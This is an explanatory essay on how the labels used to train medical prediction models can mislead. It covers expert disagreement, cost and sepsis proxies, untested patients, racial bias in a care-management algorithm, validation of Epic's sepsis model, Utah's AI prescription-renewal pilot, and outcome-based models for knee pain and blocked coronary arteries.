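### Cancer diagnosis without a gold standard

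Doctors can check a diagnosis of macular oedema with a better instrument, but they often have no such instrument for cancer. A cancer diagnosis usually depends on a pathologist's judgment of how cells look under a microscope, and pathologists can disagree about the same sample. Adamson and Welch (2019) subtitled their article on machine learning and cancer diagnosis "no gold standard". *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) cites their article for an example of a target that no recorded label fully captures.

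Waiting to see which growths spread would reveal only some of pathologists' errors. Follow-up can show that a pathologist missed a dangerous cancer. But doctors usually remove or treat a growth they call cancer, so they seldom learn whether it would have been harmless if left alone. If pathologists as a group call too many early growths cancer, a model trained on their diagnoses will do the same and still score well when tested against those diagnoses.

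Developers can at least record when experts disagree. When two pathologists say cancer and one says benign, a majority vote records the case as cancer, as if all three had agreed. A separate label for disputed cases would let the model report that experts are likely to differ. Some patients who learn this about their growth might choose monitoring over immediate surgery, although the label would not remove errors that the experts share.

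### Agreement as evidence in Utah

Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals uses agreement with physicians as a measure of performance. The system's developer, Doctronic, cites 99.2% agreement on treatment plans, but that figure came from urgent-care telehealth visits, not renewals, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of those visits. The treatment plans may have matched more often because different minor illnesses can call for the same care, or because the comparison of plans was lenient.

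For renewals, the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review decisions after the prescription has gone out, and then they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The benchmarks include agreement with the reviewing physician, the share of requests approved, patient satisfaction and speed. None of them is a patient outcome, although Doctronic must report any harm it learns of and plans an annual review of clinical outcomes.

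Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, physicians agreed with about 66 renewals and disagreed with six or seven. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical licensing board, adds that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

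Such reviews can catch a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, but not an error that the physicians share. The pilot's original drug list includes flecainide, one of the drugs that increased deaths among heart attack survivors. Doctors still use it for some rhythm disorders. If the pilot had run in 1988, the system and its reviewers could have agreed on nearly every flecainide renewal for heart attack survivors.

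The system and its reviewers can also make the same mistake because they have the same information. If a patient forgets to mention a diagnosis and the reviewer sees only the patient's answers, neither the system nor the reviewer will consider that diagnosis. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record, and the state's slides list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

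About three months after launch, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that the office knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The office had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Eleven members of the medical licensing board had asked the state to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions. By October, the state's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

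### Why expert labels are still worth having

Replacing expert labels with recorded outcomes would not solve all these problems. A doctor's decision can take into account a preference that the patient mentioned but nobody wrote down. Doctors' judgment also draws on the many treatments they have seen succeed and fail. Kaul and Khurshid point out that American doctors typically spend as long in residency, where they see the effects of treatment directly, as in medical school. But experience can miss a rise in deaths among patients who were already at high risk, as it did with the heart drugs.

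A recorded outcome may also be a poor match for the decision. Hospital admission, for example, is an incomplete measure of urgency, because someone who arrives at an emergency department in severe pain may need urgent attention and still go home that evening. Other outcomes are missing altogether. If doctors never order a test for patients they are sure don't need it, the records contain no results for those patients. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, and note that the doctors' consistent decision not to test is informative.

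Imitation also keeps a model from recommending a rarely used treatment because a few unusual patients happened to do well on it.

### Using experts where they are consistent

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using expert decisions for cases where experts are consistent, and recorded outcomes for the rest. Most records contain only one expert's decision per case, so the method has to infer consistency. It first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model is calibrated and gives a decision a probability above 95%, experts make that decision in more than 95% of such cases.

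A confident prediction may still reflect the habits of one doctor who sees most patients of a certain kind. The method therefore estimates how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more in training. A case qualifies as consistent if several experts influence the prediction and nearly all of them push it in the same direction, or if no expert has a noticeable influence. The new label is then:

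label = the expert's decision if the case is consistent, and the recorded outcome otherwise

A final model trains on these mixed labels. The labels come closer to the intended target if, in the consistent cases, experts' decisions match it more often than the recorded outcomes do.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this in a simulation that used vital signs from real emergency patients and 20 invented triage experts. Patients needed priority if they would be admitted to hospital, were over 65 or reported high levels of pain, but the outcome label recorded only admission. The experts judged older patients and those in pain accurately, but did badly with the other patients who would need admission. The AUC for identifying who needed priority was 0.80 after training on outcomes alone, 0.43 to 0.55 after training on the experts' decisions alone, and 0.86 after training on the mixed labels.

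Further simulations added bias against women. The last column shows how much women's selection rate changed relative to men's when mixed labels replaced outcome labels.

| Simulated bias | AUC, outcomes only | AUC, mixed labels | Change in women's relative selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.816 | −10 points |
| All experts turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 | −19 points |
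| One expert sees 95% of women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 | −21 points |
| All experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.602 | −59 points |

The method worked when the bias was partial or limited to some of the experts. It failed when all the experts turned away every woman, because their decisions were then perfectly consistent. Cardiologists who all believed in suppressing extra heartbeats could have caused the same failure, because the method would have treated their prescriptions as consistent and used them instead of the records of who died.

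De-Arteaga and colleagues tested mixed labels on real decisions outside medicine, using 46,544 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They compared models that ranked which reports to investigate. The outcome label recorded whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. Models trained on mixed labels identified these removals about as well as models trained on outcome labels. They were better at identifying cases in which social workers confirmed the report or the family was offered services, which the outcome label did not cover. This suggests that the hotline staff recognised risks that the outcome label missed. But confirming a report and offering services are also professional judgments, so they may share some of the hotline staff's errors.

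### Checks a developer can run

Individual error is easy to estimate. The developer gives a few hundred cases to two readers who work separately, averages the squared differences between their labels and halves the result. In the tumour example, this gives 8/2 = 4. Estimating shared error requires a measurement that does not depend on the readers' judgment, such as a cross-sectional scan for macular oedema or the size of a tumour after surgeons remove it. If a panel of four has a mean squared error of 2 against that measurement, subtracting the individual part, 4/4 = 1, leaves a shared error of 1. Patients' reports can also help. For example, knee pain can reveal problems that a radiologist's grade of the X-ray misses.

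If developers can afford to adjudicate only some cases, they should start with the test set and the cases used for design choices. The set of images that Krause and colleagues adjudicated for design choices was about 0.22% the size of their training set. Developers should also ask outside experts to review cases where the model and the panel disagree, without telling them which answer came from the model, because some of the model's apparent errors may be correct. When experts reviewed the cases in which Doctronic's diagnosis differed from the clinician's, they judged Doctronic's performance better in 36.1% of them.

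Comparing selection rates between patient groups can expose a bias that experts share. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat a large change in these rates as a warning, not proof, because groups can differ in their needs and the old labels may have been the biased ones. For early cancers and other conditions with no independent measurement, a developer can recruit a second panel from a country or medical school with different diagnostic conventions. If the two panels' average labels differ consistently, at least one panel has a shared error, but the comparison cannot show which.

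## Checking proxies taken from medical and billing records

Developers can avoid paying experts for labels by using data that hospitals and insurers already store on millions of people. Insurance claims show what each patient's care cost, and hospital records contain diagnosis codes and test orders. But most entries appear only after a patient has reached a clinician and the clinician has decided to act. The cost of a patient's care depends on how ill they were, whether they could get to a clinic, and what the doctor ordered. A diagnosis code is missing if nobody looked for the disease. A test order shows that a doctor suspected something, but the doctor may have been wrong.

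Readmission to hospital within 30 days is a common label with the same weakness. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, examined four models that predict it. They point out that readmission measures how much care people use, which depends on their insurance, their local hospitals and their willingness to seek help. A patient who relapses at home and never returns to hospital gets the same label as one who recovers.

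### Predicting cost to find need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. Industry estimates suggest they apply it to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

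The algorithm was supposed to predict health needs, but it was trained to predict a patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. Race was not an input. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

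The scores could predict cost accurately and still mislead about illness because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If two patients each have four chronic conditions, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other $8,200, a model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the difference, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

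The researchers simulated a correction to estimate the effect on the programme. They replaced White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions instead of retraining the algorithm, which would have to predict that number.

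Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
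|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but none did much worse than the others on the remaining outcomes. The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled between the first model and the last, but a developer who compared only the models' accuracy might have considered the labels interchangeable.

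Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the doctors had picked at random from patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if they had enrolled those with the worst predicted health.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, leaving the inputs and the training process unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

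The better label, a count of chronic conditions, is still a proxy. It misses conditions that nobody has diagnosed, so it may understate illness among people with poor access to care. The programme is also based on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra help, which may be wrong, as it was for the cancer patients in the pneumonia example. Obermeyer and colleagues measured who would receive help under each label but not whether those patients would do better.

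### When extra inputs make decisions worse

When a label is a biased proxy for the target, an extra input may improve a model's predictions of the label but worsen its predictions of the target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. The result therefore matters for developers who give a model every input they have, as many do, on the assumption that useless ones will have no effect.

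An invented example shows how. A clinic wants to find the patients who will have the most illnesses next year, but its label is the number of visits. Each illness leads to two visits a year, and people who live near the clinic make four more visits than others do. During the year, half of each patient's illnesses clear up and one new illness appears. Two patients each made eight visits last year:

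| | Lives near the clinic | Lives far away |
|---|---|---|
| Visits last year | 8 | 8 |
| Illnesses last year | 2 | 4 |
| Illnesses next year | 2 | 3 |
| Visits next year | 8 | 6 |

If the clinic has equal numbers of both kinds of patient, a model that uses only last year's visits predicts seven visits for each, so it ranks them equally. A model that also uses where they live predicts eight for the nearby patient and six for the distant one. Those predictions are exactly right for visits, but they put the healthier patient first. Patients who live nearby will visit more, but among patients with the same number of past visits, those who live far away are sicker.

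Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for such cases. Let Z be the extra input and X the inputs the model already has. When the model's prediction changes linearly with Z, the developer should leave Z out if these two quantities have opposite signs:

Cov(Z, label | X) and Cov(Z, target | X)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The vertical bar means "among patients with the same X". In the example, among patients with eight past visits, those who live near the clinic tend to have more future visits but fewer future illnesses. The rule would not apply if people near the clinic were so much sicker that both covariances were positive. If the label differs from the target only by random noise, extra inputs generally help, as developers expect.

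The researchers tested the idea on a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, which the original team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs, one using all 150 available inputs and the other using 128 that described current health, omitting past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients. A developer without a better label can therefore sometimes improve decisions by removing inputs.

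To apply the rule, the developer must know or assume how the input relates to the target, because the label does not show this relationship. Inputs that mainly identify frequent users of care are especially suspect. Wang and colleagues cite a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None is relevant to stroke, but all are more common in the records of people who see doctors often.

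### Sepsis and the doctor's suspicion

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns doctors before they recognise it.

Sepsis labels taken from medical records can be poor proxies because they depend partly on what clinicians suspected. Under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, a patient has sepsis if their organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers usually infer the suspicion by checking whether a clinician ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics. If every doctor missed a patient's infection and ordered neither a culture nor antibiotics, researchers would label the patient as not having sepsis.

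The label can also be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3. A model that warned two hours before that onset would look early in a test but would be five hours late by the clinicians' judgment.

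The best-known sepsis model comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to many American hospitals. The first version used antibiotics as an input. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich). Epic disputed the study, partly over how sepsis was labeled. A member of the research team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis used billing codes alone and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

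In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the model's accuracy came from scores produced after doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, including 3,766 with sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood of severely ill patients, as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. For each stay, they used the model's highest score before a given point.

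| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The middle row shows the usual test, but in 85% of sepsis cases a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. Many of the model's correct warnings would therefore have come when doctors already suspected sepsis. When the researchers removed those predictions, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

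Reliance on doctors' orders may not explain the whole drop, because sepsis is harder to predict earlier in a stay, when less data is available. Kamran and colleagues compared Epic's model with a simple one that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but no orders. Between the last two tests, the simple model's AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. The harder task could therefore account for more than half of the drop. Epic responded that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published evidence that it improved patient outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

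### The second version of Epic's model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, its warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system.

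This is much better evidence of early warning than the first version had, but false alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The results exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. The new version's alerts were also active during the study. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the sepsis label, so some alerts may have been counted as correct partly because they led to those orders.

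Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the new version's scores from clinicians. They studied 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham health system. The model's AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.85 under a public health surveillance definition (3,881 cases) and 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules (2,366 cases). The patients and scores were the same each time, so the choice of label alone changed the AUC by up to 0.09.

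Under Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. The new version therefore still ranks patients fairly well before doctors act, but part of its apparent accuracy comes from predictions made afterwards. A hospital may also still have the original version. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

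### Patients nobody tested

A sepsis label that depends on a doctor ordering a culture has the selective labels problem, in which untested patients have no result. The same problem would arise if kidney disease were equally common in two groups but doctors tested fewer people in the group that lives far from a clinic.

| | Near a clinic | Far from a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
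| Patients with kidney disease | 100 | 100 |
| Patients tested | 400 | 100 |
| Disease found by testing | 80 | 40 |
| Disease among untested patients | 20 | 60 |
| Apparent risk if untested patients count as healthy | 8% | 4% |
| Apparent risk among tested patients only | 20% | 40% |

The true risk is 10% in both groups. If the developer labels untested patients as healthy, the model learns that people far from a clinic have half the risk of those nearby. If the developer drops untested patients, the model learns that people far away have twice the risk, because doctors there test only the people who seem most ill. An accuracy test using the same records would not expose either mistake. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026), the usual ethical review would also miss them. The paper observes that a dataset can be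 secure and a model reproducible even when a label reflects too little testing instead of disease.

The most direct remedy is to test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would have left untested. Testing one in ten would find, on average, two cases among 60 untested patients near the clinic and six among 90 far from it. Multiplying by ten and adding the cases already found gives 100 in each group. With so few cases the estimate would be rough, so a real study would need a larger sample. If a test is too risky or expensive for this, developers can sometimes use what later happened to untested patients, as researchers have done for heart attacks.

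### Auditing a label

Developers can check for these problems before they build a model. They write down the ideal target and what the label records, compare the two within groups of patients, and change the label if they differ. The table applies this to the care programme and the sepsis model.

| Step | Care programme | Sepsis warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal target | How much the patient would gain from extra help | Sepsis that doctors have not yet suspected |
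| Actual label | Medical costs in the coming year | Organ damage with a culture and antibiotics |
| Comparison | Health of Black and White patients with the same score | Accuracy before and after doctors' first orders |
| Possible new label | Number of chronic conditions that flare up | Time at which reviewing clinicians would have started treatment |

The comparison for the care programme is a calibration test that uses the target instead of the label. If the score is fair to groups A and B, then at every score:

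E[target | score, A] = E[target | score, B]

Patients with the same score should have the same average need, whichever group they belong to. When patients were compared by race, the cost algorithm passed this test for cost but failed it for illness. Developers can also compare patients by insurance, distance from a clinic or how often they see a doctor.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a tool that compares candidate labels using a small sample. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it, on patients from each group who have the same label. It then uses how quickly the reconstruction errors shrink as the sample grows to estimate how many patients a model would need to learn from. If the estimates for two groups differ widely, patients with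 the same label may not be alike, and the label may mean different things in each group.

Gulamali and colleagues tested the tool on cost data like Obermeyer's, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the estimates for the two groups differed by a factor of about 1.4 (0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale). When chronic conditions defined high risk, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Using about 3% of the data, the tool thus pointed to chronic conditions as the less biased label, as Obermeyer and colleagues had found. Among low-risk patients, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

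The tool can also suggest which patients to collect more data from. Using a sample of 1,024 chest X-rays to guide collection narrowed the gap in AUC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5% across nine findings. But for consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, the AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients. Because both groups' performance can fall even when the gap narrows, developers should report each group's performance as well as the gap.

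Using a sample of 400 people from a national health survey, AEquity ranked death within five years above death within one year as a label, because the two racial groups differed less on it. Choosing that label and collecting more data from Black participants reduced the AUC gap between the groups by up to 80%. But a doctor deciding whether a patient needs help this winter may need the one-year risk, even if it is harder to predict fairly.

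AEquity compares groups with each other and doesn't compare labels with the target, so it could miss a label that is equally wrong for every group. If doctors missed sepsis equally often in Black and White patients, AEquity might not detect the problem. Finding such an error requires measuring the target itself in at least some patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that even a sample too small to train a model can show which inputs help. A clinic could examine a few hundred randomly chosen patients in person, then check which of its candidate labels best matches the doctors' findings.

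## Training on what happened to patients

Examining a few hundred patients can show which of several labels is closest to the target. With data on several thousand, a developer can use the target itself as the label. The model still receives what the doctor would see at the time, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing, but it learns to predict something that happened later. This might be the result of a better test, an event such as a death, or the patient's own report of pain. A model trained this way can learn any signs of the outcome in the X-ray that every expert overlooks, which it could not learn by copying the experts' readings.

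Every hospital stores X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays linked to patients' pain are much harder to find, according to slides on a knee study published by the National Academies. The developer has to connect each scan to the same person's later records, which may be in another hospital or a death register, and follow everyone long enough to see the outcome. The data must also include enough patients who have the outcome. If 2% do, 10,000 patients provide 200 cases, and a developer who reserves a quarter of them for testing can test the model on only 50. If the model catches 30 of those 50, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

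### Knee pain that X-ray grades miss

Doctors judge how badly osteoarthritis has damaged a knee partly by the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which a radiologist assigns from an X-ray. Researchers developed the grade decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Earlier researchers attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress. A team that included Obermeyer tested whether the grade was missing causes of pain inside the knee.

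The team used knee X-rays from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and who had rated the pain in each knee on a scale where 100 means no pain and lower scores mean more pain. The team trained a neural network on 2,877 of these people to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone, then tested it on the other 1,295. Black patients' reported pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade, but 6.1 points among patients with the same predicted score from the network. The team made the same comparison by income and education.

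| Gap in reported pain | Share explained by radiologist's grade | Share explained by network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The network's scores predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, which suggests that the network wasn't only picking up patients' race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on diverse samples of the same size. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the team also trained the network to predict 19 X-ray features that radiologists had labeled.

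The result could affect who gets a knee replacement, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get one. The team compared two rules for choosing candidates. Both required severe pain, but one also required a severe grade and the other a severe network score. The team set the cutoff for the score so that each measure classified the same number of knees as severe. Switching from the grade to the score raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%.

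Nobody knows whether the extra patients would benefit from surgery. The team had no data on how surgeons made decisions, could not tell which features of the knee the network relied on, and knew of no trial showing that the benefit depends on how the X-ray looks. The network also explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Because a doctor can ask patients how much their knee hurts, the score would be useful mainly for judging whether the pain comes from the joint, where surgery might remove the cause.

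### Deciding whom to test for a heart attack

Obermeyer and another member of the knee team, Sendhil Mullainathan, used patient outcomes to study how emergency doctors decide whom to test for blockages in the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle. The doctor can order a stress test or have a colleague thread a thin tube into the arteries and inject dye. In his slides on the work, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer estimates that up to 90% of tests are wasted, yet missed heart attacks remain a leading cause of malpractice claims.

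According to the slides, a developer also has to choose which recorded variable should stand for a heart attack. One candidate is troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. In their 2022 study, Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead used whether the patient received bypass surgery or a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open) after the test. This label is closer to the purpose of testing than a doctor's suspicion is, although it still depends on a doctor's decision to treat.

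The model learned from tested patients to predict which tests would lead to treatment. Over-testing was easy to check. Doctors had tested many patients with a low predicted risk, and those tests seldom led to treatment. Under-testing was harder because untested patients have no result. If an untested patient had a high predicted risk, the doctor might have missed the danger or noticed something reassuring that nobody wrote down.

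Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore followed the untested patients through later records. Those with a high predicted risk went on to have serious heart problems, and some died, which suggests that doctors had not simply recognised them as safe. But a frail patient might have died with or without a test. To estimate the effect of testing itself, the researchers used the fact that some emergency shifts test more patients than others. Patients don't choose their shift, so comparing shifts is somewhat like a randomised trial. Invented figures show the logic:

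| Predicted risk | Tested on low-testing shifts | Tested on high-testing shifts | Deaths after low-testing shifts | Deaths after high-testing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| Low | 5% | 15% | 1% | 1% |

Here the high-testing shifts test 20 more of every 100 high-risk patients, and two fewer of those 100 die. Among low-risk patients, ten more tests per 100 don't change the number of deaths. In the real study, the shift comparison also supported the finding that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. The comparison assumes that high-testing shifts don't differ in other ways that affect survival, such as having more experienced nurses.

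A hospital that responded to the wasted tests by cutting all testing would therefore have harmed the high-risk patients doctors were already missing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors judged risk too simply and gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. A model trained to copy the doctors' test orders would have learned both errors.

### Blocked arteries that standard criteria miss

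When a coronary artery is blocked, heart muscle begins to die, so doctors try to reopen the artery quickly. They decide who needs this largely from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The standard criteria are based on ST elevation, a raised segment in the tracing, which is a proxy for a blockage. Doctors can see the blockage itself on an angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries filled with dye. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a research review, a quarter to a third of patients whose heart attacks do not meet the criteria have a blocked artery, and they often get treatment late.

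Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence*, trained a model to predict whether a coronary artery was blocked. They used hospital records and national register data on 24,511 people who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain.

To construct the label, the researchers began with heart attack patients whose blockage appeared in the national angiography register, then added those with very high troponin who had an urgent procedure to restore blood flow. An emergency physician read the other heart attack patients' angiogram reports, and specialists helped with the unclear ones. About 9% of the final cases had no angiogram, so the researchers relied on troponin together with an ultrasound scan of the heart or an ECG. They identified a blocked artery in 467 patients (1.9%),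 only 25 of whom had an angiogram within the recommended 90 minutes.

At the same false alarm rate, the model found 62% of the blockages and the standard criteria found 27%. In every 1,000 such patients, about 19 have a blocked artery. The model would catch about 12 of them and the criteria about 5, each with about 25 false alarms. The model needed a troponin result, which can take 45 minutes. A version that used only the ECG and the patient's history found 44%.

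*International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion* (Herman, Meyers and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on 18,616 ECGs, labelled with a mixture of angiogram results and readings by two ECG experts. In a test on 2,222 other patients, the model's accuracy was 90.9% and the same two experts' was 90.8%. The experts found 73% of the blockages, more than twice as many as the standard criteria did. Experts who have learned to recognise subtle signs of a blocked artery can therefore supply much better labels than the standard criteria.

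Even the angiogram label in that test depended partly on doctors' decisions. Herman and colleagues counted a case as a blockage if little or no blood was flowing through the artery responsible, or if blood was flowing but doctors had treated the artery urgently. Of the 489 cases, 282 had little or no flow, so at least 207 counted because of the urgent treatment.

The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) describes a test of Queen of Hearts, another model trained to detect blocked arteries, on 1,032 patients for whom staff had already triggered emergency treatment. The table compares the three tests. The third test's false alarm figures are not comparable with the others because they are a share of all 1,032 patients, while the others are a share of only the patients who did not have the condition.

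| Test | Cases found by model | Cases found by standard method | False alarms, model | False alarms, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman and colleagues | 81% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Nyström and colleagues | 62% | 27% | 3% | 2% |
| American College of Cardiology | 92% | 71% | 8% | 42% |

Differences in which patients were included explain much of the variation. In Sweden, ambulance crews took people with obvious ST elevation straight to the angiography room, so the study included mostly harder cases. The American College of Cardiology's figures leave out every patient with a heart attack that staff did not suspect strongly enough to trigger emergency treatment, so they can't show how many of those heart attacks the model would have caught. A model's performance can also fall at new hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes a model whose AUC for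 detecting blocked arteries was 0.91 in its original test and 0.87 at two outside sites, although it still outperformed clinicians there.

Reducing false alarms can mean missing some blockages. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* examined 304 emergency activations at one hospital, of which 118 were false alarms. The model would have correctly identified 86 of the false alarms, but it would also have wrongly cleared about 20 of the 186 patients who needed emergency treatment.

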